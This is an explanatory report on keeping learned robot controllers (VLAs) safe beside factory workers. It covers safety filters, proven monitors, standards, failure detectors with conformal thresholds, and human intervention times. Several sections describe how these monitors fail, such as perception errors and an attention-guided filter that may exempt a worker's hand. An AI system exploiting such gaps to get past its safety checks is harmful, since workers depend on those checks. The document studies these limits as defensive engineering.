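Here, u is the action the arm will execute and u_VLA is the action the VLA proposed. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds, so the filter can run many times a second.

Suppose the worker at the illustrative bench stands still 0.8 m from the gripper, the minimum distance is 0.5 m and α is 2 per second. Then h is 0.3 m and may fall no faster than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. The VLA's command is to move straight at the worker at 1.0 m/s, so the filter cuts the speed to 0.6 m/s. At a distance of 0.6 m, the filter would allow only 0.2 m/s.

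The filter restricts only movement that reduces h. If the VLA outputs a diagonal movement of 0.8 m/s towards the worker and 0.6 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

The arm's permitted speed also depends on the worker's movement. If the worker reaches towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm may approach at only 0.1 m/s. If the worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the arm has to retreat at its top speed of 1.0 m/s. If the worker is any closer at that speed, the arm cannot satisfy the condition, and the designer has to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

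The calculation also assumes that the arm changes speed instantly. The arm at the bench needs 0.25 m to react and stop from full speed, so α must be low enough for its brakes. If α were 10 per second, the filter would not start to slow the arm until it was 0.6 m from the worker. Even with full braking, the arm would stop 0.35 m from the worker, well inside the minimum distance. With α at 2 per second, the filter starts to slow the arm at 1.0 m.

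### Tests of three filters

Researchers have tested several filters on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects while avoiding an obstacle near its target or in its path. The learned controller in the three simulations below is π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a filter that covers the whole arm and any object it holds. Sensors produce a three-dimensional map of the occupied space, and the software solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive throughout the free space, so it can serve as h for obstacles of any shape. The filter checks the condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

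Across 1,600 simulated attempts, π0.5 avoided collisions 23.1% of the time without the filter and 91.2% with it. Task completion also rose, from 49.1% to 55.5%. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the calculation, collision avoidance fell to 76.7%, a drop that matters for any robot that carries parts.

An earlier filter, VLSA, protects only the gripper. With VLSA, the robot avoided collisions in 73.0% of attempts and completed 68.1% of the tasks. It completed about the same share of tasks without a collision under both filters, 54.4% with VLSA and 52.1% with the newer one. In one group of tasks, the newer filter reduced the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%.

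Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real Franka arm. They trained the model on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl. On a cluttered table, the unfiltered arm hit several objects, while the filtered arm completed the task without a collision. In a longer trial, the arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout. This trial is the closest of these experiments to a shared workbench, but it is a demonstration and gives no collision rate.

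The filter in Agarwal (2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, is simple enough to run alongside the VLA on a laptop processor. It represents the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and the obstacle as a sixth. Software measures the obstacle's shape once at the start, then follows its position by tracking pixels from one camera image to the next. The simulation had one condition with a still obstacle and five with an obstacle moving at 0.05 m/s.

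Agarwal also tested the filter on a small real arm, with a bottle or box in its way that someone moved by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without.

A filter must also identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, get this information from the VLA itself. They examined its attention heads, parts of the network that weight some areas of the picture more than others, and found one that reliably picked out the object the arm was heading for. Their filter exempts that object and treats all the others as obstacles. If no object stands out clearly, it exempts none.

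Park and colleagues compared this attention-guided filter with one that received the obstacle's exact position only at the start. When obstacles moved, the robot collided in 71% of attempts with the filter that wasn't updated, hardly better than with no filter. When obstacles stayed still, it collided in 21% of attempts with that filter and 27% with the attention-guided one. All these tests were in simulation, and the filter protected only the gripper.

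The table gives the simulation results. The figures for the attention-guided filter are averages over four groups of tasks with moving obstacles.

| Filter | Collisions, unfiltered | Collisions, filtered | Completed without collision, unfiltered | Completed without collision, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole arm and held object (Wilkinson and colleagues) | 76.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 52.1% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm (Agarwal) | 65.6% | 27.3% | 29.4% | 50.4% |
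| Gripper only, attention-guided (Park and colleagues) | 76.3% | 26.9% | 21.4% | 55.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests used different obstacles and defined collisions differently. Agarwal counts any attempt in which the obstacle shifts by more than 1 mm as a collision. The filter reduced the collision rate from 53.9% to 13.2% when only recorded contacts between robot and obstacle are counted.

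All three filters prevented most collisions, but the arm still collided in about 9% to 25% of attempts. The test scenes were built to provoke collisions, so a normal workbench would probably produce fewer. But a person walks about 32 times as fast as Agarwal's moving obstacles.

### Errors that a filter inherits

Forward invariance holds only if h is correct, and h depends on cameras and a model of how the arm moves. Wilkinson and colleagues state that their guarantee requires a perception system that never underestimates an obstacle's extent. Even with the simulator's noise-free sensors, their filter could not protect against an obstacle that no camera had seen or a held object that slipped in the gripper. The filter can also fail when an obstacle moves fast, because the map lags behind the obstacle and the arm may be unable to retreat quickly enough.

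Agarwal measured how much perception errors reduced the filter's protection. When the obstacle moved 300 mm and then stopped, the arm collided in 46.0% of attempts without the filter, 22.4% when the filter used cameras, and 18.4% when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and position. Perfect perception would therefore have prevented only a small part of the collisions that remained with cameras. The filter did not cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximated the movement of the parts it did cover.

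Averages can also hide serious mistakes. In 6 of 624 attempts, the software that names the obstacle produced a plausible but wrong description, so the filter protected a different object. On a factory bench, an equivalent mistake would keep the arm away from a toolbox but leave the worker's forearm unprotected.

The attention-guided filter could fail in a related way because it relies on the model it is supposed to constrain. If a VLA misidentifies a gloved hand as a bracket, its attention will probably be on the hand, and the filter may then exempt the hand from protection. A separate sensor would be less likely to make the same error at the same moment.

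The filters also behave differently when no safe action exists. Park and colleagues stop the arm, whereas Agarwal's current software executes the VLA's original action and records the event. Executing the original action may be acceptable in an experiment with bottles, but near people it would remove the filter's protection in those cases.

Even a filter with perfect information does not protect against dangers that h does not account for, such as a bracket's sharp edge when h measures only distance.

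### Corrections that lead into unfamiliar situations

When a filter pushes the arm off its usual path, the cameras may show a view absent from the VLA's training recordings, which makes the model's next action less reliable. The task can then fail even though the filter keeps the arm from hitting anything.

Huang and colleagues measured this effect on a real Franka arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer with an obstacle blocking the direct path. They tested two models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with 20 attempts for each combination of task, model and method.

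Without a filter, the arm collided in every attempt, although it completed 30% to 70% of the tasks. With a filter, it never collided, but π0.5 completed only 5% of the tasks and GR00T N1.5 completed 40%.

The proposed remedy, InteR-VLA, changes the training data but not the filter. All the models learned from 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary set, people took the direct path. In one varied set, 150 of the demonstrations followed curved or offset paths with no obstacle present, and the filtered arm then completed 65% to 75% of the tasks without a collision. In another, people steered over or around obstacles that blocked the path, and the arm completed 75% to 90% without a collision.

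The filter was still necessary despite the varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues ran the retrained π0.5 models without it on the sponge task, the models avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of attempts with familiar obstacles but in only 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

This side effect is partly a safety problem, because an arm that hovers beside the worker's elbow, or repeats a movement that the filter keeps blocking, tempts the worker to reach in and take the part. Wilkinson and colleagues saw similar failures in simulation, when the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

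Another option is a filter that only brakes, keeping the arm on its planned path. The model then stays in familiar situations, but Huang and colleagues point out that such a filter can't get the arm past an obstacle blocking its path. That might be a reasonable compromise for a handover, because a worker can more easily predict an arm that waits on its path than one that swings around the obstacle. The obstacle is also often the worker's own arm, which will move.

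### Rules with a machine-checked proof

A monitor that chooses among a few responses is simpler than a filter, which chooses among a continuous range of movements, and its rules can be short enough to prove correct. Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, wrote such a monitor in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The proof applies directly to the program that would make the decisions, so nobody has to show that separate software matches the mathematics.

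The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It first assigns a risk level based on distance. Too much speed raises the level to at least "warning", too much force raises it to at least "danger", and an emergency signal raises it to "emergency". The table shows which responses each level permits.

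| Risk level | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | No | No | No | Yes |

The "emergency stop" here is a command from the monitor, so nobody has to press a button.

Rashid proves three main results for every possible input. The monitor never chooses a response the table forbids, and it lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the risk level is "safe". It always chooses the mildest permitted response, so a "warning" slows the robot without stopping it.

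These proofs rule out some programming errors that testing could miss, such as a rare combination of readings that leaves the robot running during an emergency. They don't establish that the sensor readings are accurate or the thresholds are safe. The theorems would still hold if someone set the stopping distance to 1 mm, or if a camera showed an empty room with a worker in it. Rashid evaluates each moment separately, so the proofs also don't show that the arm can stop in time. The monitor has run on seven written scenarios but not yet on a robot or with live sensors.

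A proof also can't show that the rules are the right ones. For example, if the monitor triggers a protective stop when contact force is too high, the stopped robot could keep a trapped hand pinned even though the monitor followed its rules.

### Whether a filter can count as a safety function

The optimisation inside a filter is conventional mathematics, so engineers could probably verify it as they do other safety software. They would still need a guaranteed maximum time for each calculation, but the experiments report averages or percentiles. Agarwal's optimisation finishes within 2.2 ms in 99% of cases. Park and colleagues' filter takes 49.3 ms on average in a control cycle of 50 ms, so some cycles probably overrun.

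Reliability is a much larger problem. In Huang and colleagues' 240 filtered attempts with familiar obstacles, the arm never collided. This rules out, with 95% confidence, collision rates above about 1.2% per attempt. At a bench with 500 handovers per shift, a 1.2% rate would mean six collisions each shift. Performance level d, the default for a protective stop, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

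Learned perception is the hardest part to certify. A designer could replace it with a safety-rated scanner and use the scanner's distance reading to cap the arm's speed. The filter would then work much like ordinary speed and separation monitoring, and would lose much of its ability to steer the arm around people.

Standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, give little help with learned components. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) note that mature standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. The most detailed guidance is their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

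They suggest classifying each use of AI by its influence on safety. The examples in the table apply their levels to the illustrative bench.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A learned camera system that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that warns technicians of a worn brake |
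| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model that helps engineers write the stop logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A VLA whose movements make the protective stop trigger more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A VLA behind limits that hold whatever it does |

ISO and the IEC also sort AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no adequate methods were known in 2024. Deep learning models probably fall into class II or III.

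At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. A class III model has no accepted route at any other level, so it matters whether the VLA at the bench belongs in level C or level D. One example of level C from ISO and the IEC is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a VLA that keeps heading for the worker does that. The designer can argue for level D if the certified limits already assume the worst movement the model could choose.

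TR 5469 offers guidance without mandatory requirements, according to Nemko, a certification company. ISO's earlier report on machine learning in machinery is no substitute because it excludes safety-related sensors and controls that use AI, according to the abstract published by AI Standards Hub (2021).

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being prepared. Its first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The second part will provide guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI, and the third will give examples. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a project page from the Serbian standards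 body ISS.

### A simple limiter around the learned controller

For now, the most practical arrangement is to put the learned controller inside a simple, certified limiter that contains no AI. ISO and the IEC call this a "safety cage", and they prefer a system that can tolerate a failure to one that relies only on better AI. They list two alternatives: a conventional controller that takes over when a monitor detects a problem, and several models that vote on the output. Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes, which is hard to show when they were trained on similar data.

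In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, ISO and the IEC warn that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using it. A safety filter between the vision-language-action (VLA) model and the certified limiter can reduce this problem. The filter adjusts the movement before it reaches the limiter, and the limiter stops the arm if the filter fails. The designer does not count the filter's protection in the safety calculation, so the filter may use ordinary cameras and learned software.

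The two layers need compatible settings. At the illustrative bench, the certified system triggers a protective stop if the arm is moving at full speed less than 1.09 m from a person. With α at 2 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, the filter does not slow the arm until 1.0 m, so the protective stop would come first and the filter would be of little use. Lowering α to 1.4 per second makes the filter start to act at about 1.21 m. Even after a delay of 0.1 s, the arm begins to slow at 1.11 m, just before the protective stop would trigger. If the worker stands still, the arm can then keep moving without a stop.

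The filter can't use the same settings during the handover, because a minimum distance of 0.5 m would keep the part out of the worker's reach. In these experiments, the equivalent problem is solved by exempting the target object from the filter, but exempting the worker's hand would remove the protection where the gripper is closest. For the last half metre, protection at the bench has to come from the certified speed and force limits, or from delivering the part by tray.

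## Detecting failure and calling in a person

Speed limits and safety filters can keep the arm from hurting the worker, but they don't ensure that it delivers the bracket. An arm that has missed its grasp or is held back by a filter needs help, and a supervisor with several benches can't watch for this all day. Developers therefore add a failure detector, software that estimates during each task whether the robot is likely to fail and calls a person if so.

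### Signs of trouble

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) defines a robot as failing once it stops making meaningful progress, for example because it has missed the object, frozen or started to move at random. Detectors check for signs of this in the model's inputs, outputs and internal calculations, and in the progress of the task.

Some VLAs give a probability for each number they output, but in practice a low probability is a weak warning of failure. *SAFE* (2025) compares many detectors by how well their scores separate failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Detectors based on these probabilities scored between 44% and 54% on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA.

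Disagreement between successive plans is more informative. Many VLAs plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the overlapping parts differ. If one plan takes the gripper to the left of a clamp and the next takes it to the right, the difference is large. A robot may change its plan once for a good reason, so *VLA-FAIL* averages the differences over time and raises an alarm only if the disagreement persists.

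A detector can also compare the current scene with the training data. But robots often complete their tasks in unfamiliar scenes, so one that called for help whenever something looked new would make many unnecessary calls. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) changed the camera angle, lighting, layout, wording and other conditions in 1,400 simulated runs, and OpenVLA still completed 751 of them. It failed in 77.5% of runs with a changed camera angle but only 27.5% of those with a changed layout.

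The detector in *SAFE* is a small neural network trained on successful and failed runs. Its input is the VLA's internal features, the lists of numbers the model computes just before it outputs an action. In some simulations, the features from failing runs of different tasks clustered together, which suggests that one detector could cover tasks that weren't in its training data.

Training labels also affect what a detector learns. *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal start. Ma and colleagues instead mark when the failure begins. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out everything after that point, because a detector trained on the aftermath may learn to recognise a part on the floor instead of a grip about to slip.

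All these methods can miss a robot that smoothly and confidently does the wrong thing, such as delivering the wrong bracket. A separate model that watches the camera images and judges progress may catch this, though usually only after the mistake is visible. The model also needs enough recent footage to recognize failures that develop slowly. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robotics competition entry, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checked three cameras once a second, but 10 seconds of history was too short to recognize failures such as repeatedly missing the same grasp.

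### Conformal prediction

A detector produces a score and triggers an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting this threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit.

Suppose the integrator of the illustrative bench wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful handovers. The integrator records 99 successful handovers and sorts the highest score from each from lowest to highest. The threshold is the 95th score. If the next successful handover comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. In general, for N recorded runs and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

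The calculation works for any detector, but the guarantee covers only successful runs. A useless detector would keep to the 5% limit and still miss nearly every failure.

It also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new run could have been any one of the recorded runs, so the order of the runs carries no information. A new type of bracket, a moved lamp or an updated model can break this assumption. *SAFE* includes tests that apply thresholds set on familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones. On three of five benchmarks, the detector gave more false alarms than the chosen limit.

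Podolinsky and colleagues set a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures detected before they happen. If no threshold meets both targets, their method returns none. This happened in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets. When the method returned a threshold, both targets held in every experiment on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of cases and the detection target in 57% to 90%.

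A more conventional method always returned a threshold, but it met the false-alarm target in at most 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and 21% on unfamiliar ones. Getting no threshold is more useful to an integrator, because it shows before installation that the detector isn't good enough.

### Asking before acting

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced calibrated requests for help with KnowNo, a system for handling ambiguous instructions. If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, a language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score. Conformal prediction then removes options that score too low. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

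In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo had a target success rate of 85%. It chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%, asking for help in 67%. Without help, it chose a correct plan in 62% of trials and completed the task in 51%. In a sorting task with several steps and a target of 75%, a robot arm completed 74% of trials, largely because it asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

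The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can physically carry out its plan. Later work tries to relax these limits. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) aims to reduce the unnecessary questions that arise when poor confidence scores leave too many options in the set. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by running whole tasks, because one uncertain movement can affect everything that follows.

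In the bench example, this kind of request is useful when the worker says "give me the other one". The robot can light up two brackets and wait for the worker to point, which takes a few seconds.

### Detection on real robots

Detectors perform best on tasks they have been calibrated for. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on a real arm that poured marbles, hung up a mug, put a mango in a drawer and folded a towel. The detector compares the run so far with human demonstrations of the same task. Its accuracy, calculated separately for failed and successful runs and then averaged, was nearly 95%, more than 20 percentage points above the best earlier method. The robot and the objects started in closely matched positions each time, and the controller was a smaller model than a VLA.

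Failure detectors do much worse on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* tested them on a real Franka arm performing 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. On the tasks left out of training, no detector scored above 64%, where guessing would score 50%.

An alarm is also more useful before a failure than after it. Podolinsky and colleagues tested their detector on eight real tasks and counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came by the time the robot went wrong. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, the detector caught 47.6% of failures on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unfamiliar ones. It did better than the other detectors they tried on the real robot, but for most failures the alarm would come too late to prevent the mistake or would not come at all.

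Waiting for more evidence makes failure detection more accurate, but the robot may drop a part in the meantime. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues detected 69% of failures a quarter of the way through a run, with false alarms in 15% of successful runs. Three quarters of the way through, they detected 93% of failures, with false alarms in 11% of successful runs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose the illustrative bench runs 600 cycles in a busy shift and three of them fail. A detector that catches 90% of failures raises 2.7 true alarms on average. If it also raises an alarm in 2% of the 597 successful cycles, it adds about 12 false ones, so only about 18% of its alarms are real.

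Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which comes from Bayes' rule:

share of real alarms = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of cycles that fail, TPR is the share of failures the detector catches, and FPR is the share of successful cycles that trigger a false alarm. Half of the real-robot runs in *SAFE* were failures. With π at 50%, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Results from a balanced test set can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be in a factory.

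A rate of three failures in 600 cycles is realistic. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that inserted and soldered motor cables in a factory for just over five hours and failed twice in 324 operations. Operators found both failures during routine quality checks and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

The table applies several error rates to the 600 cycles. The second row assumes that a 95% accuracy applies equally to failed and successful cycles. The last two rows use Zhu and colleagues' results after 60 robot actions. Those results come from scenes they had deliberately altered, so error rates would probably be lower on a normal bench.

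| Detector | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms per shift | False alarms per shift | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 90% | 2% | 2.7 | 12 | 18% |
| 95% accuracy | 95% | 5% | 2.9 | 30 | 9% |
| Simulation, one check | 70.7% | 12.5% | 2.1 | 75 | 3% |
| Simulation, any alarm so far | 83.5% | 50.7% | 2.5 | 303 | 1% |

The last two rows describe the same detector. Checking once at step 60 gives false alarms in 12.5% of successful runs, but half of all successful runs had triggered at least one alarm by then. An integrator should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate per cycle, because a low rate per check can still produce a call every few minutes.

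The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45% for half of the alarms at the bench to be real. A second check that rejected 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones would leave the supervisor with 2.4 true alarms and 1.2 false ones. However, the detector would then miss more failures, and the second check would help this much only if the two checks made different mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same camera.

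Some failures aren't worth detecting early. If each false alarm takes the supervisor 30 seconds, 12 of them take six minutes, while repairing three failures at 47 seconds each takes less than two and a half minutes. The detector makes more sense where a failure can ruin an expensive part or block the line. With five benches, the supervisor would also get about 73 calls a shift, 60 of them false, and people tend to respond less carefully to alarms that are usually wrong.

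### Waiting for help

The robot needs a safe way to wait for help before it calls anyone. At the illustrative bench, the arm can stop, keep hold of the part and remain in monitored standstill. In Yu and colleagues' system, the robot's request joins a queue, and the software assigns the earliest request to the next idle operator. Waiting times therefore depend on how many robots need help at once.

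Humanoids can't always wait this way. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that a humanoid needs power to balance, so it may fall on someone if an emergency stop cuts the power. Moving to a neutral standing position first can also be dangerous if the robot is holding something or people are close by. In September 2026, the institute described a monitor it developed with Siemens that alerts an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. The alert has to come while the robot still has a safe option.

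The person called in needs to know what the robot was trying to do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes an extended-reality display that shows the robot's proposed movement in the actual workspace, so a person can take over before an error. The detector from Podolinsky and colleagues also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp. But on unfamiliar real tasks, its first prediction was only 8% better than always choosing the most common type, so a supervisor should treat the label as a hint.

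### Correcting the robot and handing back control

A person can settle a choice between two brackets with a short answer, but may have to take control of the robot when a part jams. Yu and colleagues add an intermediate step in which the robot moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. The operator then doesn't have to start with the robot in an awkward position, but at a shared bench the backward movement is a hazard. It must obey the same speed and distance limits as any other movement, and it shouldn't begin while the worker is reaching in to pick up a dropped part.

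People's corrections are often no better than the robot's own actions. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, and only 51.8% to 69.9% of their corrections were better than the robot's action, based on a calculated estimate of how much each action helped the task. This estimate doesn't measure how well people prevent injuries, but the result suggests that a supervisor needs practice with the controls before taking over near a worker.

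Switching control between the robot and a person can also cause problems. *ROVE* (2026) cites earlier findings that a mismatch between the person's control device and the robot can make a robotic hand jump abruptly at takeover, and that the robot may perform worse afterwards. At the bench, the arm should stop before each change of control. The supervisor should then confirm that the worker is clear, and the VLA should restart at low speed with a new image.

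Another AI model could answer some calls for help in place of a person, but the evidence for this is thin. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could take over up to three times per run when the learned controller got stuck. The developers could not attribute any gain to these interventions. On one task, two monitored runs scored much higher than the controller alone, but GPT-6 Astra did not intervene in one of them.

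### Learning from interventions

Each correction shows what a person did in a situation the robot couldn't handle, so developers can use it as training data. The idea goes back to DAgger, an algorithm designed to help learned controllers recover from mistakes. Recorded demonstrations contain few examples of recovery, because skilled people rarely make mistakes. In DAgger, the learned controller acts, an expert specifies what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the algorithm adds the answers to the training data.

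*UniIntervene++* (2026) outlines the methods that followed. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while in ThriftyDAgger the software triggers the takeover based on how unfamiliar and risky the situation is. Sirius weights parts of the recordings differently, treating a takeover as a sign that the person had lost trust in the robot. RLIF learns mainly from the fact that someone stepped in, so the correction itself doesn't have to be good.

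These methods can reduce the need for help. Yu and colleagues ran three rounds of work with retraining in between, and report an intervention rate less than half that of earlier methods that need full-time supervision. In *Mulligan* (2026), the robot did useful work while it learned, but an operator had to watch every run and take over when necessary. The operator and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 runs across three real tasks, and the share of time under human control generally declined from round to round.

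*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) goes further and uses no new corrections after an initial stage. Up to 96 robots shared their experience, and the software used the failures to select relevant parts of successful runs for more training. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The method saved skilled operators' time, but people still had to label each run as a success or failure and reset the scene.

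Factories may find the mean time between interventions more useful than a success rate. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes this measure because frequent small interruptions can cost more than one difficult failure. The two repairs in the motor factory average one every 2 hours and 35 minutes. But the measure also improves if the detector misses more failures or the supervisor stops answering, so an employer should record missed failures as well.

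Retraining the robot also affects the detector. If the bench's robot improves from three failures a shift to one and the detector stays the same, only 7% of the alarms are real. The new model may produce different internal features, in which case the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), the robot receives updated models between task runs, within the same session. For a robot working near people, each update would also require reopening the risk assessment, and in the EU a controller that keeps learning this way would probably count as self-evolving.

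### Calls that protect people

Most of these detectors catch task failures, such as a missed grasp, where an unanswered call for help delays production. A late reply can lead to an injury when a person's safety depends on the answer.

Calling a supervisor is too slow to rely on when the arm is close to someone. In one simulation by Podolinsky and colleagues, the detector produced a new score every 0.4 seconds, and the arm at the illustrative bench can travel 0.4 m in that time. If a supervisor then took two seconds to answer, the arm could move another 2 m, far more than the distance to the worker's hand.

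Reliability is another obstacle. If three failures occur per shift and a detector misses 10% of them, it misses one about every 27 working hours. If each missed failure could injure someone, that rate would be tens of thousands of times what performance level d allows. Seligmann and colleagues state that safety around people cannot depend solely on their detector's predictions.

The training labels also record only whether the robot completed its task. A run in which the robot delivers the bracket but knocks the worker's elbow counts as a success, so a detector trained on such labels would not learn to raise an alarm. The worker therefore needs a way to report discomfort without waiting for a prompt. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment on how robots move around people,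 in which feedback that people volunteered reflected their sense of safety better than feedback the system requested.

When a hazard threatens people, the safety system has to stop the robot before calling a person. The person who answers decides whether work can resume, and if nobody answers, the robot stays stopped. The table shows how this could work at the illustrative bench.

| Event | Automatic response | What the person does | If nobody answers |
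|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's request could mean two brackets | The arm waits and lights up both | The worker chooses one | The worker gets no part |
| The gripper misses a bracket three times | The arm stops and calls the supervisor | The supervisor corrects the grasp or takes over | Production at the bench waits |
| A hand comes too close to the moving arm | The safety system triggers a protective stop | The supervisor checks that the worker is clear before restarting | The arm stays still |
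| The arm stops while pressing on a hand | The safety system limits the force, and the arm backs off if it can do so safely | The worker or a co-worker releases the brake by hand | The hand may stay trapped |

If the arm traps a worker and can't back off, a person still has to release it. The release therefore has to be within reach of the worker's free hand, because a remote supervisor may not answer and a co-worker may not be nearby.

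## Whether a person can intervene in time

Freeing a trapped hand limits an injury that has already begun. To prevent an injury, a person has to notice a wrong movement, understand that it is dangerous, decide to stop the robot, reach the button and press it. The robot then needs time to stop; at the illustrative bench, the arm travels another 0.25 m after the press if its controls react to the button as quickly as to the scanner.

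### From a wrong movement to a standstill

Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, divided the time it takes to stop a robot during maintenance into human perception, decision and movement, followed by controller and braking time. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, proposed equations for the human part. Perceiving a movement typically takes 0.05 to 0.2 s, and longer if the movement is hard to see. The time to reach the button follows Fitts' law, which relates the duration of a hand movement to the distance and size of the target:

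T = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance to the button, S is the button's size and k is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 s. If the button is 4 cm wide and 40 cm from the worker's hand, the reach takes 0.24 to 0.41 s. A worker holding a bracket in both hands needs extra time to let go of it first.

The model also covers people who never press the button. The arm hits someone if the person presses it too late or wrongly decides that the movement is safe. Moving the button closer makes a late press less likely, but it doesn't help someone who sees no danger.

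### Reaction times in experiments

Most of the experiments on stopping a robot by hand date from the 1980s, when the main concern was technicians who programmed robots at close range. In their pilot experiment, Helander and colleagues asked nine men to watch an arm move back and forth and to hit a button if it went past its target. It overshot three times in every 20 to 30 movements. At 15 cm/s, the men took about 0.40 s to hit the button and the arm overran by 6 cm. At 45 cm/s, they took only about 0.25 s because the error was easier to see, but the arm overran by 10.9 cm.

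They also cite an experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in which the robot moved towards the participant when it should have risen. Participants took 0.53 s on average to stop it. The times varied widely, and the average plus two standard deviations was 1.42 s. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) says participants stopped the robot by releasing a button they were already holding, but the conference paper says they pushed one. If they only had to let go, the 0.53 s doesn't include time to reach for a button.

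Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed twelve men moving a hand from a touch pad to a stop button on the same pendant. They took 0.11 to 0.17 s. The timer started when the hand left the pad, so these times don't include noticing a problem or deciding to press the button.

In all these experiments, people expected the robot to go wrong and had little else to do. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot*, tested less favourable conditions with five students and four industrial workers. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when their task was more demanding, the light was dim or the movement began at the edge of their view. All three could apply to a worker assembling brackets beside a robot.

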